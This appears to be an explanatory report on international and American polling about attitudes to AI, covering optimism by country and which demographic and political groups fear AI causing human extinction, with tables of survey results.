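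Views of AI have also recently become more negative in many countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people in Ipsos surveys who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks grew in many countries between 2022 and 2025. From 2025 to 2026, that share fell in 17 of the 28 countries surveyed in both years. In Britain, it fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

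### Why some countries worry more

The Lloyd's Register Foundation suggested in 2022 that people are optimistic about AI where companies develop it, because they expect to share in the profits, while countries that adopt it late get the disruption without the wealth. This fits China, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It does not fit the United States, which leads the world in AI but was lukewarm in 2021 and among the most worried countries in 2025. The foundation suggested that religion might explain the American exception. Iceland and Estonia are also exceptions, since they were among the ten most optimistic countries without being centres of AI development.

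Economic expectations better predict how a country views AI. In an earlier 30-country edition of its survey, Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI tended to be those where most people expected it to benefit the national economy, among them Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia (Ipsos, *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*). The English-speaking countries fit the same pattern, with less excitement and lower economic expectations. Only 18% of Britons think AI will improve the national economy over the next three to five years, and Americans are the most likely of all 32 publics to think it will make theirs worse. But expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable opinion of AI, so the correlation is unsurprising and doesn't explain why Thais expect gains where Americans expect losses.

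Workers' fear for their own jobs doesn't explain the gap. In Britain, 22% of workers think AI is likely to replace them, compared with an average of 35% across the 32 countries. American workers are also less likely than workers elsewhere to expect this, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Britons and Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effects on their countries than about its effects on themselves. Ipsos' explanation is that Americans expect others to collect the benefits because they distrust their institutions and see the economy as rigged for the rich. It adds that many see a risk "to humanity as a whole", though the sources of American pessimism it lists are mostly economic.

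Trust in government is the other common explanation, and some of Pew Research Center's results fit it well. In India, 89% of people trust their country to regulate AI effectively and 19% are mainly concerned. In Israel the figures are 72% and 21%. In Greece they are 22% and 47%, and in the United States 44% and 50%. Indonesia fits less well, since 74% trust their country but 32% are mainly concerned, close to the middle of the 25 countries.

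India's 89% is questionable, though, because only 46% of Indians told Pew they had heard even a little about AI. At least 43% of the population therefore trusted the government to regulate something they hadn't said they had heard of, and they were probably expressing confidence in the government generally. Party loyalty also affects trust. In 2025, with a Republican president in office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. Enthusiasm for AI could also increase trust, since people who like a technology have less reason to demand strict control of it.

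People in richer countries have heard much more about AI (the correlation with national income per head is 0.81) and tend to be more worried about it. Within most countries, however, young adults have heard the most about AI and are more enthusiastic than older adults. So hearing more about AI doesn't by itself make people fearful, and something else about rich countries must explain their greater worry. Using AI may affect attitudes more than hearing about it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies use AI more, at work and in private, and have seen more benefits from it. YouGov found in 2025 that adoption also varies between Western countries.

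Online samples in poorer countries over-represent educated city-dwellers, but this can't fully explain those countries' optimism about AI. Pew interviewed Indians and Nigerians in their homes and still found them less concerned than Americans. In the Melbourne study, the differences between emerging and advanced economies remained after controlling for age and education.

### Extinction and loss of control across borders

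Few people in the United States, the Netherlands and Britain have named AI when asked, without a list of options, what could cause human extinction. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people did so in surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, as did about 9% of Britons in a survey by Rethink Priorities. When YouGov gave people a list of possible causes, about one in six Britons and Americans picked AI. Seeing AI on a list probably accounts for much of the difference, although the surveys also differed in date and sample.

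The gaps between 7%, 9% and 11% are too small, and the surveys too different, to show that the Dutch are more afraid of extinction than Americans. In Pew's survey, 50% of Americans and 34% of the Dutch were mainly concerned about AI, yet Americans were no more likely to name it as a cause of extinction. Americans are also more concerned than Britons about AI in daily life, by 50% to 39%, but the two publics picked it from YouGov's list about equally often. General attitudes to AI in a country are therefore a poor guide to how many of its people fear extinction, even between countries as similar as these, and there is still less reason to rely on them for Nigeria or Vietnam.

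All three unprompted surveys come from rich Western countries. Deltapoll's 2023 poll covered Japan, Singapore and South Korea, but it measured agreement with the CAIS statement, not fear of extinction. For China, India, Brazil and the countries of Africa, there appears to be no published national poll on how likely people think AI is to end humanity or how much that possibility worries them.

The nearest evidence is about loss of control, which would not necessarily mean extinction. Public First found that losing human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears in the 15 countries it studied, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors, and many people described AI that "takes control". Seven of the countries are emerging economies (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam), so the fear may well be common outside the West. But the result combines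 all 15 countries, and most of the people who reported this fear could have been in the eight richer ones.

In every round of the World Risk Poll, Gallup has asked people around the world to name, in their own words, the greatest source of risk to their safety. This comes close to an unprompted question about AI risk, but the question is about daily life, so even someone convinced that AI will end humanity in 2050 could truthfully name traffic or crime. Gallup also groups any answers about AI with other internet and technology risks.

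International polls on AI don't help measure longtermist values either. Neither the World Risk Poll nor Pew's 2025 survey included a question about how much people care about future generations, and the World Risk Poll's questions have never extended more than 20 years into the future.

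## Within a country, who worries about AI ending humanity?

Americans without a degree are about as likely as graduates to fear that AI will end humanity, and poorer Americans are about as likely as richer ones. Age made a large difference in 2023 but not in spring 2026, and liberals have recently become more worried than conservatives. The results by group on extinction questions all come from American polls, so they test the "elite" half of the claim only in the United States.

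### Education, income, sex and race

The table shows how each group answered YouGov's extinction question in spring 2026. "Concerned" combines the answers "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned". If only an elite feared extinction from AI, concern would rise with education and income.

| Group | Very concerned | Concerned | Not concerned | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 20% | 46% | 32% | 22% |
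| College degree | 14% | 43% | 48% | 10% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 20% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 14% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Over $100,000 | 15% | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| Men | 16% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 20% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| White | 14% | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Black | 25% | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 27% | 47% | 28% | 26% |

Concern was three points lower among graduates than among non-graduates, and six points lower in the highest income group than in the lowest. Both gaps go against the elite claim but could be due to chance. In a poll of this size, the education gap would have to be about eight points, and the income gap about ten, to be clearly real.

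Nearly half of graduates were unconcerned, compared with a third of people without a degree, who were twice as likely to be unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer, 59% of those without a degree were concerned, compared with 47% of graduates. The split by income was almost the same, with 60% of the lowest income group concerned and 48% of the highest. It is unclear how the unsure would answer if pressed, but there is no sign here that more education or income makes people more concerned.

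Total concern also hardly varied by race, though Black and Hispanic Americans were nearly twice as likely as white Americans to be very concerned. The poll included only 141 Black and 156 Hispanic respondents, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

Answers to one question about extinction slightly support the elite claim. In August 2025, when YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 21% of those with family incomes over $100,000 chose AI, compared with 15% of those under $50,000. But richer people picked more causes in general, including nuclear war (58% against 48%) and climate change (37% against 29%), and were less likely to say they didn't know. The six-point gap on AI could again be due to chance.

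A degree or a six-figure family income is a broad definition of an elite. Critics have in mind AI researchers, donors and philosophers, who are too few to show up in a poll of 1,100 people. Such a poll can show that many other people share the fear, but not whether these groups are more afraid than everyone else. The closest group in the polls is people who have worked in the technology industry. In early 2026, 43% of them told YouGov they were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

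### Hopes for AI differ more than fears of extinction

General attitude questions divide Americans much more sharply. In the same spring 2026 poll, YouGov asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative:

| Group | Expect positive effects | Expect negative effects |
|---|---|---|
| No degree | 25% | 48% |
| College degree | 42% | 40% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 24% | 47% |
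| Over $100,000 | 44% | 37% |
| Men | 39% | 40% |
| Women | 23% | 50% |

Women and men were one point apart in their fear of extinction, though one would expect from these answers that women would be much more afraid.

Graduates are optimistic about AI despite their concern about its harms. They were as concerned as other people about AI replacing jobs (76% in both groups) and more concerned about its use to create harmful weapons (79% against 69%). They probably see more benefits too, which would fit the kinds of work they do, though pollsters didn't ask why.

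Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, also found that concern about particular harms has little to do with social position. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems, from deepfakes and job losses to weaponised drones and superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially everything. Extinction was not on the list. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others, so the study averaged each person's ratings into a single score and tested whether 12 traits could predict it.

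The 12 traits mostly couldn't predict how concerned a person was. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned, but age, education, household income, social class, politics and self-reported knowledge of AI made no detectable difference. Together the 12 traits explained 8% of the variation in people's scores, so using them to guess a stranger's level of concern would be only about 4% more accurate than guessing the average every time. A sample of 403 can miss modest differences, but it would probably have revealed an elite that was much more worried than most people.

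### Young and old

In 2023, concern about AI ending humanity differed most clearly by age. That April, 60% of Americans under 30 told YouGov they were concerned about it, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In a poll the same month, Elsey and Moss also found that the share of people who thought extinction from AI was at all likely fell with age.

Old and young people were equally concerned about nuclear weapons and world war, but young people were far more concerned about climate change, asteroids and alien invasion. Young people were also more likely to expect extinction soon, with 30% of under-30s saying that humanity was at least somewhat likely to die out within ten years, compared with 13% of over-65s.

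By spring 2026 the age gap in concern about AI had disappeared. YouGov found that 43% of under-30s and 44% of people aged 65 and over were concerned, compared with 43% and 48% in the two age groups in between. Concern had fallen by 17 points among the youngest group and risen by 14 among the oldest, while the national figure had barely changed. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only two or three hundred people in each age group, but the reasons for them aren't clear from the polls.

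Younger people may still be more likely to name AI as a likely cause of extinction. In August 2025, 21% of under-30s put it among the three most likely causes, compared with 11% of over-65s. Younger people are also more pessimistic about AI in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 American adults drawn from a probability-based panel. It found that 47% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over.

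### People who use AI or know about it

The best evidence that AI ending humanity is an elite worry is that people more familiar with AI are more likely to be concerned about it. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In a late 2024 YouGov survey reported by MarketingProfs, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% of all respondents.

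Age probably explains much of the gap in worry between frequent ChatGPT users (63%) and non-users (37%), but not all of it. In April 2023 ChatGPT was less than six months old, so its frequent users were early adopters, who tend to be young. That year 60% of under-30s were worried, compared with 30% of over-65s. Age could therefore account for almost the whole gap if nearly all frequent users were under 30 and nearly all non-users were over 65, but the real groups must have been more mixed. The gap could also mean that the fear began with a technically minded minority who had read the warnings.

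On other threats too, the differences between frequent users and non-users resemble those between young and old. Frequent users and non-users were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), as were young and old people. Non-users were less concerned about some of the other threats, as were older people. Younger people also report knowing more about AI. In August 2025, 34% of under-30s told YouGov they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of over-65s. To separate the effects of age and familiarity, a pollster would have to compare users and non-users of the same age.

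If some of the gap between AI users and non-users did remain, it might be because using a chatbot makes people more aware of what it can do, or because people who already find AI important are quicker both to try it and to worry about it. Either way, the fear would not be limited to an elite for long, because AI use has spread. YouGov (2025) found that about a third of Americans were using AI tools at least weekly by June 2025. Even in 2023, more than a third of people who never used AI were concerned that it would end humanity.

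On general questions about AI, the relationship with use is reversed, and people who use AI more are less negative about it. In the June 2025 poll, 27% of weekly users expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of all Americans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in summer 2026 that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. Similarly, the 2021 World Risk Poll found that, worldwide, people with internet access were more hopeful about AI than people without it.

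These results are compatible with the higher fear of extinction among users, since a person can expect AI to improve society and still worry that it might destroy it. Many people in the AI industry hold both views, and the 2023 poll suggests that many early users did too. It is unclear whether frequent users still fear extinction more than other people do, because the later results on use are about general attitudes to AI.

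### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, YouGov found that conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals, at 45% to 42%. By September 2026, liberals were the more worried group, because their concern had risen to 61% while conservatives' had barely changed, at 44%.

The divide seems to be recent. In October 2025 Travis M. found no link between politics and overall concern about AI, and said the subject had not been politicised "yet". There was a hint of a divide in early 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In spring 2026 YouGov found 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned about extinction, a gap that could be due to chance, while independents were the least concerned at 38%. The spring figures are by party and the September figures by ideology, and many Democrats don't call themselves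 liberal, so comparing the two can't date the change exactly.

Other polls from September 2026 also show a partisan divide, though its size varies. In Public First's poll for Politico, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, according to The Express Tribune. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap on a broader question, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks "very serious".

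President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and made AI development a national priority, and his supporters may be following his lead. If so, his influence has been limited. Conservatives' concern has not fallen since 2023, though it has not risen as liberals' concern has.

Republicans seem more worried about AI than Democrats when polls limit how many likely causes of extinction people can choose. Elsey and Moss found that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI when they could choose only the likeliest cause. When people could choose three, in August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. Much of this difference arises because more Democrats choose climate change (56%, compared with 12% of Republicans, in the August poll), which leaves them fewer choices for AI. Questions about AI alone are the better guide to partisan differences.

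Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to fear extinction from AI, but more than two in five conservatives fear it too. This divide differs from the one the elite claim predicts, and these conservatives are unlikely to be the people Gebru and Torres had in mind.

### Many believe it, but few put it first

A weaker version of the elite claim could still be true given these results. Ordinary people may share the fear when a pollster asks about it, while only a small group considers it one of the world's most important problems.

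In The Argument's June 2026 poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but Jain reports that only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That means only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI among their top two issues. AI was a top-two issue for roughly 7% of voters who thought extinction likely and about 6% of those who did not. These estimates are rough because they come from rounded percentages, but they suggest that believing AI will probably kill everyone hardly affects whether a voter treats it as a leading political issue.

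Voters can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two, so the poll does not support its headline that these voters "don't care". Someone who worries about both extinction and the rent may reasonably expect a politician to do more about the rent. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their lives, after which opinion can change quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The poll also predates the warnings of September 2026, so AI may have become a higher priority for voters since.

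Many people's belief in the danger may also be weak. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 Americans in June 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, but a minority of very high answers pulled it up. Half put the chance at about 15% or less, the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% answered exactly zero. A 15% chance of everyone dying would still be an extraordinary danger, so people who give such an answer but rarely think about the risk may not mean the number literally. Rethink Priorities also cautions that respondents may not fully grasp what different probabilities imply.

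People who reject the CAIS statement often do so because of priorities and not because they think AI is safe. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers recruited 1,101 Americans in 2023, showed them the statement and asked them to explain their answers. They then sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed. Some people gave more than one reason:

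| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep control of AI | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

Many of those who had other priorities objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and some considered AI a real but smaller problem. Some who ruled out extinction still wanted AI monitored carefully. One person in the "not yet" group complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take down a text message. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". AI has advanced a lot since they answered, so "not yet" is the reason most likely to have become less convincing. The sample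 was also not representative of the country, and the reasons people give can be justifications they think of afterwards.

In 2023, young people were the age group most likely to think AI could cause human extinction. Yet Rethink Priorities found that 18-to-24-year-olds were also the most likely to reject the CAIS statement, which calls for making it a global priority to reduce this risk, though a majority of them still agreed with it. One possible reason is that, among people who disagreed, 43% of the younger half said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half. Many of those who gave this reason mentioned climate change. Rethink Priorities had not planned this comparison in advance and wants a larger study to confirm it.

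People can give the risk low priority and still support doing something about it. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue, according to The Express Tribune. Even among Trump's voters, 44% favoured a pause. But respondents can support a policy in a poll without giving anything up, and few voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI high enough that it was likely to decide their vote.
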